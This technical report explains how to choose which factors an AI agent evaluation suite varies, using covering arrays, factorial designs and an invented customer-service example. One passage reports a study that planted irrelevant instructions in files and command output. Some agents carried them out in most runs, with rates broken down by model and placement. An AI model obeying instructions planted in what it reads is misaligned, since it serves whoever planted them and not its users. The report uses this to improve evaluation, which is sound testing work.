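# Choosing which task parameters an AI evaluation suite varies: covering arrays and factorial designs

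## The problem of choosing which combinations to test

An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks on which developers run an AI system to measure how well it works. Each task can come in many versions. A customer asking for a refund may write in English or in Hindi, politely or angrily, with or without a digression, and any of these details can change whether the system gets the task right. Evaluators who care about all of them soon have more versions than they can run, and two older fields offer methods for choosing among them. Software testers use covering arrays, small sets of test cases in which every pair (or every triple) of settings occurs together at least once. Statisticians use factorial designs, which select test cases so that evaluators can estimate how much each setting, alone or in combination with others, changes the score.

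### Tasks, factors and effects

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using software tools. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one execution of a model or agent on one task. Two runs of an identical task can end differently.

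A factor is something the suite varies, and its levels are the values it can take. A combination is one level chosen for every factor. A surface factor is a feature of a task that can change while the skill under test and the correct outcome stay the same. For example, translating a refund request into Hindi should not change whether the shop owes the refund.

Two factors with two levels each are enough to show what can happen to a score. Suppose an agent handles a set of tasks in English and in Hindi, with and without a related distractor, meaning text on the same subject as the request that has no bearing on it. These success rates are invented:

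| | No distractor | Related distractor |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 86% |
| Hindi | 84% | 60% |

The main effect of a factor is the change in score when that factor changes level, averaged over the other factors. Scores average 88% in English and 72% in Hindi, so the main effect of moving from English to Hindi is −16 points. They average 87% without the distractor and 73% with it, so the main effect of adding the distractor is −14 points.

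The distractor lowers the score by 4 points in English and 24 in Hindi, so no group of users in the table loses 14 points. An interaction is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Here it is the difference between the two losses, 20 points. (Statistics textbooks often halve the difference to put it on the same scale as the main effects.) Without an interaction, the distractor would lower the Hindi score by 4 points too, and the bottom right cell would be 80%.

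Interactions this large occur in real agents. In *HEPTABENCH*, a framework for testing agents on particle-physics calculations, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of tools for symbolic algebra, and its share of successful runs on eight tasks rose from 8% to 79%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every run without the tools. Even without a result for GPT-5.5 with the tools, these figures show that the effect of the tools depends on the model, because a success rate of 100% cannot rise.

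### A customer-service suite with seven factors

The running example is an invented suite for a customer-service agent. The agent reads a customer's message and some company documents, uses tools to look things up or change records, and either reaches the correct outcome or doesn't. The suite has seven factors.

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| User language | English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili | 4 |
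| Service type | retail, airline, telephone, banking | 4 |
| Distractor text | none, unrelated, related | 3 |
| Prompt format | plain text, Markdown, JSON | 3 |
| User tone | polite, angry | 2 |
| Tool-description length | short, long | 2 |
| Document order | relevant document first, relevant document last | 2 |

The number of combinations is the product of the number of levels in each factor, here 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,152. One more two-level factor would double it. Anthropic recommends starting a new suite with 20 to 50 tasks. Running 20 tasks once under every combination takes 23,040 runs, and running them three times takes 69,120.

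Each factor added to a real suite multiplies the number of runs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, crossed 30 retail tasks with two user languages, six user simulators, four agents and three repetitions, for a total of 4,320 runs, and left the language of the agent's own documents to separate experiments. Researchers sometimes test every combination when there are few factors. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crossed six factors to get 144 combinations. To cover them all, it ran the agent only once on each, so a surprising result for any one combination could be due to chance.

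An evaluator needs fewer tests if the suite doesn't have to include every full combination. A t-way combination is a choice of levels for t of the factors, whatever the levels of the others. For example, "Hindi with a related distractor" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and 96 of the 1,152 full combinations contain it. An evaluator who only wants to cover pairs needs to test just one of those 96.

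Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2018), in *On a Combinatorial Framework for Fault Characterization*, give a rule for counting t-way combinations. Write Λ(t; v₁, …, vₖ) for the number of them when k factors have v₁, …, vₖ levels. Then

Λ(t; v₁, …, vₖ) = v₁ · Λ(t − 1; v₂, …, vₖ) + Λ(t; v₂, …, vₖ),

where Λ is 1 if t is 0, and 0 if t is larger than the number of factors left. The first term counts the t-way combinations that involve the first factor, and the second term counts the rest. For pairs this means taking the factors in order and multiplying each one's levels by the total number of levels that come after it:

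- user language: 4 × 16 = 64
- service type: 4 × 12 = 48
- distractor text: 3 × 9 = 27
- prompt format: 3 × 6 = 18
- user tone: 2 × 4 = 8
- tool-description length: 2 × 2 = 4

There are 169 pairs in total. The number of triples is found by multiplying each factor's number of levels by the number of pairs among the factors after it, then adding the results: 4 × 105 + 4 × 57 + 3 × 30 + 3 × 12 + 2 × 4 = 782. A single combination contains 21 pairs, one for each way of picking two factors out of seven, and 35 triples, so a small number of well-chosen combinations can cover many pairs and triples.

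Colbourn and Syrotiuk, like many software testers, use "t-way interaction" for what this report calls a t-way combination, whether or not those settings affect the result. In statistics, an interaction is an effect on the score. For example, Hindi with a related distractor is a pair of settings, but we need data to show that the two factors interact.

### Changing one factor at a time

An obvious way to test fewer combinations is to pick a baseline and change one factor at a time. For the customer-service suite, the baseline could be the first level in each row of the table: English, retail, no distractor, plain text, a polite user, short tool descriptions, relevant document first. The baseline and every single-factor change from it make 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 14 combinations. The results are easy to interpret, because if the score drops when only the language has changed, and by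 more than it varies between repeated runs, the language is the reason.

Now suppose the agent fails only when a user writes in Hindi and the conversation also contains a related distractor. The Hindi combination has no distractor, and the combination with the related distractor is in English. All 14 combinations pass, and they would still pass if the evaluator ran each of them a hundred times, because none of them includes both settings.

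This approach covers 99 of the 169 pairs of settings. The baseline contains 21 pairs. Each of the other 13 combinations adds six, because its one new setting forms a new pair with the setting of each unchanged factor, for a total of 78. The 70 missing pairs are those in which both settings differ from the baseline. Coverage of triples is lower, at 230 out of 782.

Software has many places where a failure may occur only under a particular combination of values. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a few lines of code that check whether a pressure is below 10 and, only if it is, whether a volume is above 300. The faulty line is inside the second check, so it runs only when both conditions hold. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a similar failure, which occurred when an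 altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the delivery rate was below 2.2 litres per minute.

Changing one factor at a time can miss beneficial interactions as well as harmful ones. *Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) illustrates this with an experimenter who tries a rabbit hutch empty, then with only a doe, then with only a buck, and concludes that a hutch is no way to get rabbits. The paper also describes an experiment at SKF, a bearing manufacturer, whose engineers tested all eight combinations of two levels each of heat treatment, cage design and outer-ring osculation (how closely the ring's groove fits the balls). Cage design had little effect, but raising the other two factors together increased bearing life fivefold. Firms had made bearings of this kind for decades, and Box attributes the late discovery to most engineers having changed one factor at a time.

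One-at-a-time testing does well under some conditions, mainly when the effects of the factors simply add together and results barely vary between runs. In the two-by-two table, an evaluator who saw only the 90%, 86% and 84% would add the two losses and predict 80% for the last cell. If the factors did not interact, that prediction would be right and testing the fourth cell would be a waste of money. But the evaluator can't tell from those three cells whether the factors interact.

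### Coverage, location, detection and measurement

The best replacement for the 14 combinations depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. *Coverage, Location, Detection, and Measurement* (Colbourn and Syrotiuk, 2016) distinguishes four tasks. The abstract of a talk with the same title at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, defines each task. These definitions use "interaction" in the software testers' sense.

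| Task | What the tester finds out | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | whether any interaction significantly affects behaviour | covering array |
| Location | which interactions do | locating array |
| Detection | which interactions do, found efficiently | detecting array |
| Measurement | how much every interaction affects behaviour | factorial design |

Coverage is the least demanding. Colbourn and Syrotiuk's 2018 paper illustrates its limits with the example of pooling every suspect item and testing the pool. That one test can show that something is defective, but not which item. A failing run in the customer-service suite poses a milder version of this problem, since any of its 21 pairs could be responsible except those that also occur in runs that passed.

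A locating array removes the ambiguity by giving each possible small set of faulty combinations its own pattern of passes and failures. Finding the set from its pattern can still take a long search. A detecting array meets a stricter condition, so the tester can find the faulty combinations by crossing out every t-way combination that appears in a passing run and keeping the rest. Both kinds of array rely on the assumption that the number of faulty combinations is at most some fixed limit.

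Measuring interactions is the most demanding goal, and an evaluator who has measured all of them also knows which ones matter. Colbourn and Syrotiuk recommend ordinary experimental designs for this when there are few factors or when many tests can be run. Locating and detecting arrays are for cases with many factors and few tests, such as the 75-factor file-transfer system on which Colbourn and Syrotiuk demonstrated them.

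Covering every pair of settings can take fewer runs than measuring the effect of each factor, even in a small design. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), from the documentation of a statistics program, compares two designs for seven factors with two levels each. A factorial design with eight runs contains every pair of settings exactly twice, while a covering array needs only six runs to contain every pair at least once. But any two factors have four pairs of settings, and six runs cannot be divided equally among them. The covering array is therefore unbalanced, with some settings occurring together more often than others. When a statistician compares the average scores for two levels of one factor, part of the difference may come from another factor.

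JMP also lists the conditions under which testers usually choose covering arrays: a test either succeeds or fails, it is typically deterministic, and repeating it is wasteful because the result will be the same. Agents meet the first condition if the grading is pass/fail, but they break the other two. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each run will pass three runs in a row about 42% of the time. For coverage, it is a worse problem that an agent can pass a test of a combination it often fails. In the weakest cell of the two-by-two table, Hindi with a related distractor, the agent succeeds 60% of the time. A single run is therefore more likely to pass than to fail, and an evaluator would be wrong to cross out that combination after one pass.

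The purpose of the suite determines which of the four tasks an evaluator faces. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the intergovernmental International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends matching the statistic to the objective, with mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk.

A company deciding whether to accept a new version of its agent is mostly interested in the worst case, meaning whether some pair of settings breaks the agent. A covering array suits this purpose, especially for what Anthropic calls a regression suite, which checks that the agent can still do what it used to and should have a pass rate near 100%. Failures in such a suite are rare enough to investigate individually. If the agent fails half its runs, as it may on a suite of deliberately hard tasks, nearly every pair will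 appear in some failing run, and the evaluator will learn very little from coverage alone.

Diagnosis starts from a known problem. If a few settings reliably cause failure, the evaluator needs a locating or detecting array to identify them. If some settings only lower the score, the evaluator needs a factorial design to estimate by how much.

To report an average score, an evaluator must also decide what to average over. The four cells of the two-by-two table average 80%. But if 70% of customers write in English and 30% in Hindi, and one conversation in ten contains a related distractor in either language, the agent succeeds 87.2% of the time on average. An evaluator can calculate the average for any mix of customers from estimates of the main effects and the interaction. A plain average over the rows of a covering array weights each setting by how often it appears in the array, regardless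 of how often it occurs among customers.

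## Which surface factors change scores, and how to define them

Every factor in the customer-service suite multiplies the number of combinations, so each one should be justified, ideally by evidence that agents behave differently when it changes. Recent experiments provide such evidence for several of the seven factors, though the effects often depend on the model and the task, and some come from the scoring method.

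### The language of the customer and of the company

In experiments on retail and airline tasks, Chen separated two language factors that an evaluator could easily treat as one. The user language is the one the simulated customer writes in, English or Chinese. The environment language is the language of the company policy, tool descriptions and tool error messages that the agent reads.

Changing the user's language had no detectable effect on the success rate, but it did affect how often one of the four agents stalled. Chen defines a stall as at least five replies in a row with no tool call and no more than two tokens (word fragments) each. On retail tasks, this agent stalled in 6.5% of runs with an English-speaking customer and 13.2% with a Chinese-speaking one. On airline tasks, it stalled more often in English (9.7%) than in Chinese (4.3%). The effect of language differed by 12 points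 between the two types of task (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 16.3), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The environment language mattered more. For the same agent on the retail tasks, translating all three documents into Chinese cut stalling from 9.8% to 1.8% of runs and raised the success rate by 5.6 points. Translating only the tool descriptions cut stalling to 0.6% and raised success by 9.6 points, so the effects of translating each document don't simply add up. But Chen ran the English baseline at least a day before the runs with one translated document, on a service that doesn't let users pin a model version, so part of the difference could come from a change to the model.

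### Distractors

In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) studied distractors that are instructions. They took 89 command-line tasks for agents, removed a piece of information the agent needed from each, and put it back as a cue in a file or program output that the agent would come across. Next to the cue they placed an irrelevant instruction, such as saving the operating system's kernel version to a file. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved similar shares of the original tasks (73% and 70%), but GPT-5.5 carried out the distractor in 73% of the runs in which it saw one, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 6%.

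The distractor's relevance made a large difference. MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, ignored 88% of distractors that contained nothing specific to the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files and 50% of those that matched the task itself. Two open-weight models carried out the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the useful cue was next to it. Agents carried out 66% of distractors in shell command output, 53% in code comments and 73% in data files, but only 11% in media and other binary files, which models may not be able to read reliably. Each task had its distractor in only one place, so some of the variation between these four rates may be due to differences between the tasks.

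These results support separate levels for related and unrelated distractors in the customer-service suite. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the suite's distractors contain no instructions. Mavali and colleagues designed their distractors never to interfere with the main task when carried out, so an evaluator who looked only at success rates could have missed the problem. A suite with distractors should therefore also record actions that nobody asked for.

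### How much material the agent has to search

An agent in a real company has to find the relevant document among many others. For *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records and wrote eight tasks based on events that happened there. In half of the 192 runs, the agent could see everything an employee in that job could see, which was hundreds of files. In the other half, it had only the files, typically nine, that one of two experts had picked for the task. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

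Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with the full set, a difference of 8.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). They lost those points while searching, as they read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of criteria with the selected files and 72.8% with the full set. Once they had read it, they met a similar share of criteria, 82.7% with the selected files and 84.2% with the full set.

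Selecting the files raised Grok 4.6's score by 12.8 points but Claude Opus 5's by only 6.2, which roughly halved the gap between them. Switching from one expert's files to the other's also changed the score on a task by 6.6 points on average. None of these figures is precise, because they come from eight tasks from a single company.

Whether the amount of material is a surface factor depends on the suite's purpose. The correct outcome is the same with nine files or 775, but the larger set also tests the agent's ability to find things. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent applies the refund policy correctly should keep the number of files fixed.

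### Prompt wording and format

*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, is the largest experiment on prompt format. It varied five features of multiple-choice prompts together: the style of the option labels (6 levels), the separator between options (7), the order of the options (6), the wording of the instruction (13) and whether solved examples come before the question (2), for 6,552 versions of each question. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the accuracy of the model OLMo ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the version.

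Habba and colleagues also calculated the main effect of each feature. Mistral's accuracy, for example, varied by 8 points between wordings of the instruction. Greek letters were the best option labels for one model and third best for another, so the effect of label style depends on the model. Choosing the best level of each feature separately produced better prompts than taking the best prompt tried so far, until the number of samples reached tens of millions. This suggests that particular combinations don't account for most of the effect.

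All of the models in DOVE are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included larger ones. They made four kinds of change to the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, that each kind caused:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrase |
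|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts, while extra characters and added context lowered the smallest model's scores much more than the others'. These estimated drops are biased upward because each is the worst of several variants and comes from a single run per prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also reports that small models are more sensitive to the prompt than large ones, although one of its measures shows the opposite for Qwen models.

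Paraphrasing can change the results on individual questions even when it barely changes the average score, as is the case for most models in the table. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five runs for each wording. When Qwen3 8B answered a TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time if the wording was the same, and 17.2% of the time if it was different. Changing the wording increased this disagreement in 11 of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, and in the twelfth the model got only about 1% of questions right. In a larger experiment that included a tool-calling benchmark, the median model succeeded with some wordings and failed with others on at least a fifth of the tool-calling tasks.

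If a new wording helps on some tasks and hurts on others, its main effect can be close to zero even though it matters a lot to individual users. The evaluator will notice this only by running the same tasks under each wording.

Reordering the parts of a prompt may affect scores more than rewording them. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compares six prompt templates for answering questions from supplied documents. Four templates that differed mainly in wording gave similar results, but performance fell when the question came before the documents. This gives some support for a factor like document order, though the suite moves the relevant document, not the question.

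### Effects that come from the scoring

Some reported sensitivity arises because the scoring method fails to recognise correct answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Those scores came from a common method that compares only the probabilities the model assigns to the options, not the answer it writes. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On a mathematics benchmark, scores from an automatic scorer that recognised equivalent expressions were about as stable as those from the language model.

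This may explain part of the very large range in DOVE, where the scorer picked whichever option most resembled the response. It does not explain everything, because when Hua and colleagues had people check the answers, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of questions.

A scoring error can also affect some levels of a factor more than others. In Chen's experiments, the grader overwrote the customer database with the correct solution and did not restore it, so when Chen's software graded a run afterwards, it often credited the agent with work the agent had not done. Correcting this lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points depending on the agent, and a different agent then scored highest.

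Varying the language makes such errors more likely. Suppose the grader for the customer-service suite looks for "500" in the agent's reply. If the agent replies in Hindi and writes the amount in Devanagari digits, the grader will fail a correct answer, and the evaluator will record an effect of language. Reading a sample of failed runs from each level of each factor is a quick way to catch this.

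### From a task to factors and levels

The evaluator begins by listing everything about a task that could change. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists factors to consider for US military testers, who often work with systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The lists cover users, prompts, documents and answers. For example, O'Brien suggests varying the number of typos, their type and the importance of the misspelt word. A distractor document can be irrelevant, relevant in a different context, or recognisable as a distractor only by reasoning.

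Many of O'Brien's candidates are not surface factors. If the document collection doesn't cover the topic of the question, the correct answer becomes "I don't know". If the answer is spread over several documents, the task tests an additional skill. Such candidates are worth testing, but in separate tasks.

Trying out the system is another way to find candidate factors. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution*, explored how language models summarise code. They noticed that outdated comments sometimes led to false summaries, and that comments at the top of a function had a different effect from comments inside it. They therefore made each kind of comment a separate factor, either present or absent.

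Most factors have too many possible values to test them all, so the evaluator groups values that the agent will probably treat alike and tests one from each group. In the customer-service suite, Spanish can stand for widely written languages in the Latin alphabet, Hindi for languages in other scripts, and Swahili for languages with less text to train on. These groupings are guesses and may be wrong. In DOVE, switching the letters that label quiz options between Greek and Roman changed models' scores, though a person would hardly notice the difference. The evaluator can check each group by running a few tasks with a second value from it, such as Portuguese from the group that Spanish represents.

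For a quantity such as the length of the tool descriptions, the levels should be far enough apart to produce a visible effect but still realistic. If the system has a known threshold, at least one level should fall on each side of it. Two levels can't reveal an effect that peaks in the middle, so an evaluator who suspects such an effect needs a third level.

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, show what a finished list can look like. They tested whether agents can operate single parts of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider, and described the page around each part with eight "scene factors". The benchmark has 2,910 tasks, which divide among the levels as follows:

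| Scene factor | Levels (number of tasks) |
|---|---|
| Theme | light (2,600), dark (310) |
| Spacing | comfortable (2,595), compact (315) |
| Layout | isolated card (1,866), seven others (1,044) |
| Placement | centre (2,456), four corners (454) |
| Scale | default (2,634), small (272), large (4) |
| Similar elements on the page | one (2,266), two (398), three (206), four or more (40) |
| Guidance | text (2,476), visual (250), mixed (184) |
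| Clutter | none (1,751), low (666), medium (339), high (154) |

Guan and colleagues required the 30 tasks for each type of component to include at least three with a dark theme, three with compact spacing and four with clutter. Minimums like these ensure that a level appears, but not that any particular pair of levels appears together. For example, only four tasks use the large scale, so at least four of the eight layouts never appear with it.

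Finally, the evaluator has to state which combinations are impossible or meaningless. For example, temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, so it may have no effect if the model always picks the most probable word. Ackerman and colleagues exclude these redundant combinations with a logical rule.

All 1,152 combinations in the customer-service suite are possible. If the evaluator added an eighth factor, the number of documents, with the levels "one" and "several", crossing all eight factors would give 2,304 combinations. But the relevant document's position can't vary when there is only one document, so a rule has to remove the 576 combinations that pair "one" with "relevant document last", leaving 1,728. The evaluator could avoid the rule by merging the two factors into one with three levels: a single document, relevant document first of several, and relevant document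 last of several. This also gives 576 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

Rare combinations are still allowed. For example, few angry customers write in Swahili about a bank account, but the agent has to serve those who do.

### Keeping the variants equivalent

A change meant to affect only a surface factor can easily also alter the correct outcome or the skill under test. If company policy requires the agent to pass angry customers on to a person, changing a customer's tone from calm to angry changes the correct outcome. The correct outcome also changes if a related distractor includes the fact that the customer has already had a refund for the order.

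Software can check some of this. For the airline tasks, Chen had a model translate the instructions into Chinese, then ran a script to confirm that every identifier, date, flight number, airport code and numeral was still there, and that the translation contained no Latin text that wasn't in the English. Chen left names, addresses and order numbers in the database untranslated, along with any values that the tools accept only in English, so that an agent wouldn't fail just because a tool rejected a translated word. A script can't tell whether a sentence's meaning has changed, so Chen relied on a single reading for that, without a second translator.

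Checking whether a variant keeps the original meaning takes judgement. Romanou and colleagues accepted a variant if the correct answer was unchanged and the prompt still contained all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples of each change on each benchmark, and three experts also checked some of the riskiest changes, such as deleted or merged words. The variant kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of cases. Faghih and colleagues required the whole meaning to stay the same, and human annotators agreed with their automatic checks on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. At that level of agreement, faulty variants could explain an effect of a point or two, but could hardly explain the difference between 6.6% and 17.2%.

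For agents, the most direct test is to confirm that a known solution still works on the variant. Mavali and colleagues did this for their command-line tasks, and four of them also independently reviewed every task. Hua and Lian asked two outside reviewers whether the files available to the agent contained enough evidence for each of 72 grading criteria. The reviewers found one real gap. Two of the experts' hand-picked selections also lacked evidence until the expert added a file. Without these checks, failures caused by missing files would have looked like the agent's mistakes.

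### Service types with their own tasks

Tasks are nested in service types if each task exists in only one of them. Comparing service types then also means comparing different tasks. Chen could show that the effect of user language on stalling differed between retail and airline, but not why, because the two domains have different tasks and tools and the airline tasks are harder.

Suppose the customer-service suite has five tasks for each service type, and success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over five tasks has a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 9 × √2, or about 13. Banking could easily score 13 points below airline even if the service type had no effect. Repeating the runs would not help, since it would only measure the same ten tasks more precisely.

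Writing tasks from a shared template solves this. In one template, a customer wants to cancel something within the period the policy allows: an order in retail, a ticket at an airline, a contract with a telephone company or a credit card at a bank. The rule, the number of documents and the number of tool calls are the same each time. The total of 23,040 runs for 20 tasks under every combination is based on templates like this, with a version of each task for all four service types.

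Templates have the drawback of removing real differences between the services. Airline policies, for example, may be more complicated than retail ones. A company that wants to know where its agent does worst should use realistic tasks for each service, though it will then be comparing whole sets of tasks. It can still measure the effect of language or tone within each service, as long as every task appears at every level of those factors.

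Any surface factor can be confounded with task difficulty. In ComponentBench, success rates on tasks with medium clutter were 14.3 points lower for agents that saw only a screenshot, and 0.2 points lower for agents that also received a text description of the page. This difference may come from difficulty rather than from an interaction between clutter and the way the agent sees the page, because each task has a fixed amount of clutter and clutter was one of the ways to make tasks hard. The gap between the two kinds of agent grew with difficulty, from 4.6 points at the easiest level to 21.9 at the hardest. To separate clutter from difficulty, an evaluator would have to run the same task with and without clutter.

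### Factors nobody listed

A design can't measure the effect of a factor that is missing from the list. Suppose all the company documents in the customer-service suite are in English, and the agent fails when both the customer and the documents use Hindi. The failure won't appear in any of the 1,152 combinations, even across all 69,120 runs of the full suite. In Chen's results, someone who varied only the user language would have concluded that language made no detectable difference to the success rate, but translating the documents raised it by 5 points or more for one agent. A missing level can also hide failures. The suite has no language written from right to left, so it can't reveal problems with Arabic.

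If an unlisted factor changes during the experiment, its effect can also be mistaken for that of a listed factor. A change to the model might have caused this error in Chen's comparison of translated documents. Hua and Lian guarded against it by alternating between the full and the selected files over the same period, so that any change to the models would affect both equally. Running the combinations in random order gives similar protection, though it doesn't identify the unlisted factor.

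The list therefore needs regular additions from outside the design. Habba and colleagues took their five features from a survey of earlier studies and say that others may matter too. Ackerman and colleagues recommend exploring again whenever a new model comes out, since some factors may stop mattering and new ones may appear. O'Brien suggests having testers use the system without a script and label each result with the conditions at the time. A company whose agent is already in service can label real conversations the same way, starting with the ones that went wrong.

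## Covering arrays: every pair or triple of settings at least once

Changing one factor at a time takes 14 combinations in the customer-service suite and leaves 70 of the 169 pairs of settings untested. By choosing the combinations differently, an evaluator can test every pair with 16. Such a set of combinations is called a covering array. For some problems mathematicians know how to construct the smallest array, and for the rest a program has to search for a good one.

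### Definitions

*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) defines a covering array CA(N; t, k, v) as a table with N rows and k columns. Each column is a factor with v levels, and each row is a combination to run. For any t columns, every combination of their levels appears in at least one row. The number t is the strength, so an array of strength two covers all pairs and one of strength three covers all triples. In a mixed-level covering array, MCA(N; t, k, (v₁, …, vₖ)), the factors can have different numbers of levels. The customer-service suite needs an MCA(N; 2, 7, (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2)) with as few rows as possible.

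An orthogonal array is stricter because every t-way combination must appear equally often, which is λ = N/vᵗ times if all factors have v levels. Equal counts help in estimating effects but require more rows. Colbourn gives a covering array of strength three for ten two-level factors with only 13 rows, out of 1,024 possible combinations. Any three of those factors have eight triples of settings, so an orthogonal array of strength three must have a multiple of eight rows, and the smallest one for ten factors has 24.

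The difference is larger for the customer-service suite. An orthogonal array must include each of the 16 pairs of language and service type equally often, so its number of rows must be a multiple of 16. It must also include each of the nine pairs of distractor and prompt format equally often, so the number of rows must be a multiple of 9 as well. The array therefore needs at least 144 rows.

### How the number of rows grows

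Each row covers only one of the 16 pairs of language and service type, so a covering array for the suite needs at least 16 rows. In general, an array of strength t needs at least as many rows as the product of the t largest numbers of levels. For strength three in the customer-service suite, that is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 rows.

More levels or a higher strength raise this bound quickly, but it doesn't depend on the number of factors. The true minimum grows with the number of factors, but only logarithmically when t and v are fixed. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) sketches why this growth is at least logarithmic and proves that it is at most logarithmic.

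The number of rows, N, must grow at least logarithmically with the number of factors, k, because all the columns must differ. If two columns were identical, no row would pair the first level of one factor with the second level of the other. A column with N entries and v possible levels can take vᴺ forms, so k is at most vᴺ, and N is at least log k / log v.

To see that it needn't grow faster, fill a table at random. Each row contains a given t-way combination with probability 1/vᵗ, so all N rows miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. Writing C(k, t) for the number of ways to pick t factors out of k, the expected number of missing t-way combinations is

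C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.

Once this falls below 1, some table must have nothing missing, since the number missing is a whole number and can't be 1 or more in every table if its average is below 1. Solving for N gives

N > log[C(k, t) · vᵗ] / log[vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1)].

C(k, t) is at most kᵗ, so the right-hand side grows no faster than a multiple of log k.

For pairs of two-level factors, mathematicians know the exact minimum number of rows. N rows are enough for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Six rows are enough for ten factors, and ten rows for 126. Covering triples or larger combinations takes more rows, but extra factors still add relatively few. For 20 factors with five levels each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 rows to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all 4-way combinations. With 30 factors, they needed 3,749 rows for the 4-way combinations, 24% more.

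### Sixteen rows for the customer-service suite

The minimum of 16 rows is attainable. The construction starts from an orthogonal array of strength two with 16 rows and five columns of four levels each. The first two columns run through all 16 pairs of digits from 0 to 3. Each of the other three columns, written as a 4 × 4 grid, forms a Latin square, in which every digit appears once in each row and column. Overlaying any two of these squares produces every pair of digits exactly once.

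Four changes turn this into an array for the suite:

- The first two columns become language and service type, with the levels in their usual order.
- In the third column, 0 means no distractor and 1 an unrelated one, while 2 and 3 both mean a related distractor.
- In the fourth, 1 means Markdown and 2 JSON, while 0 and 3 both mean plain text.
- The fifth column splits into three two-level columns. The digit 0 means polite, short, first; 1 means polite, long, last; 2 means angry, short, last; and 3 means angry, long, first.

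The split works because the four patterns contain every pair of settings for any two of those factors, and each digit in the fifth column appears with every digit in each of the other columns.

| Row | Digits | Language | Service | Distractor | Format | Tone | Tool descriptions | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000 | English | retail | none | plain text | polite | short | first |
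| 2 | 01123 | English | airline | unrelated | JSON | angry | long | first |
| 3 | 02231 | English | telephone | related | plain text | polite | long | last |
| 4 | 03312 | English | banking | related | Markdown | angry | short | last |
| 5 | 10111 | Spanish | retail | unrelated | Markdown | polite | long | last |
| 6 | 11032 | Spanish | airline | none | plain text | angry | short | last |
| 7 | 12320 | Spanish | telephone | related | JSON | polite | short | first |
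| 8 | 13203 | Spanish | banking | related | plain text | angry | long | first |
| 9 | 20222 | Hindi | retail | related | JSON | angry | short | last |
| 10 | 21301 | Hindi | airline | related | plain text | polite | long | last |
| 11 | 22013 | Hindi | telephone | none | Markdown | angry | long | first |
| 12 | 23130 | Hindi | banking | unrelated | plain text | polite | short | first |
| 13 | 30333 | Swahili | retail | related | plain text | angry | long | first |
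| 14 | 31210 | Swahili | airline | related | Markdown | polite | short | first |
| 15 | 32102 | Swahili | telephone | unrelated | plain text | angry | short | last |
| 16 | 33021 | Swahili | banking | none | JSON | polite | long | last |

The evaluator can replace each 3 in the third and fourth columns with any level, row by row, because the other three digits already provide every pair the suite needs. Here each 3 always becomes a related distractor or plain text, which doubles the number of rows with those settings. An evaluator might choose the settings most likely to cause trouble, or the most common ones.

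Adding a factor may not require more rows. Suppose the evaluator adds an eighth factor, whether the customer's message contains typos, which doubles the number of combinations to 2,304. Putting typos in rows 2, 4, 5, 7, 12, 13, 14 and 16 of the 16-row array covers all the new pairs without adding a row.

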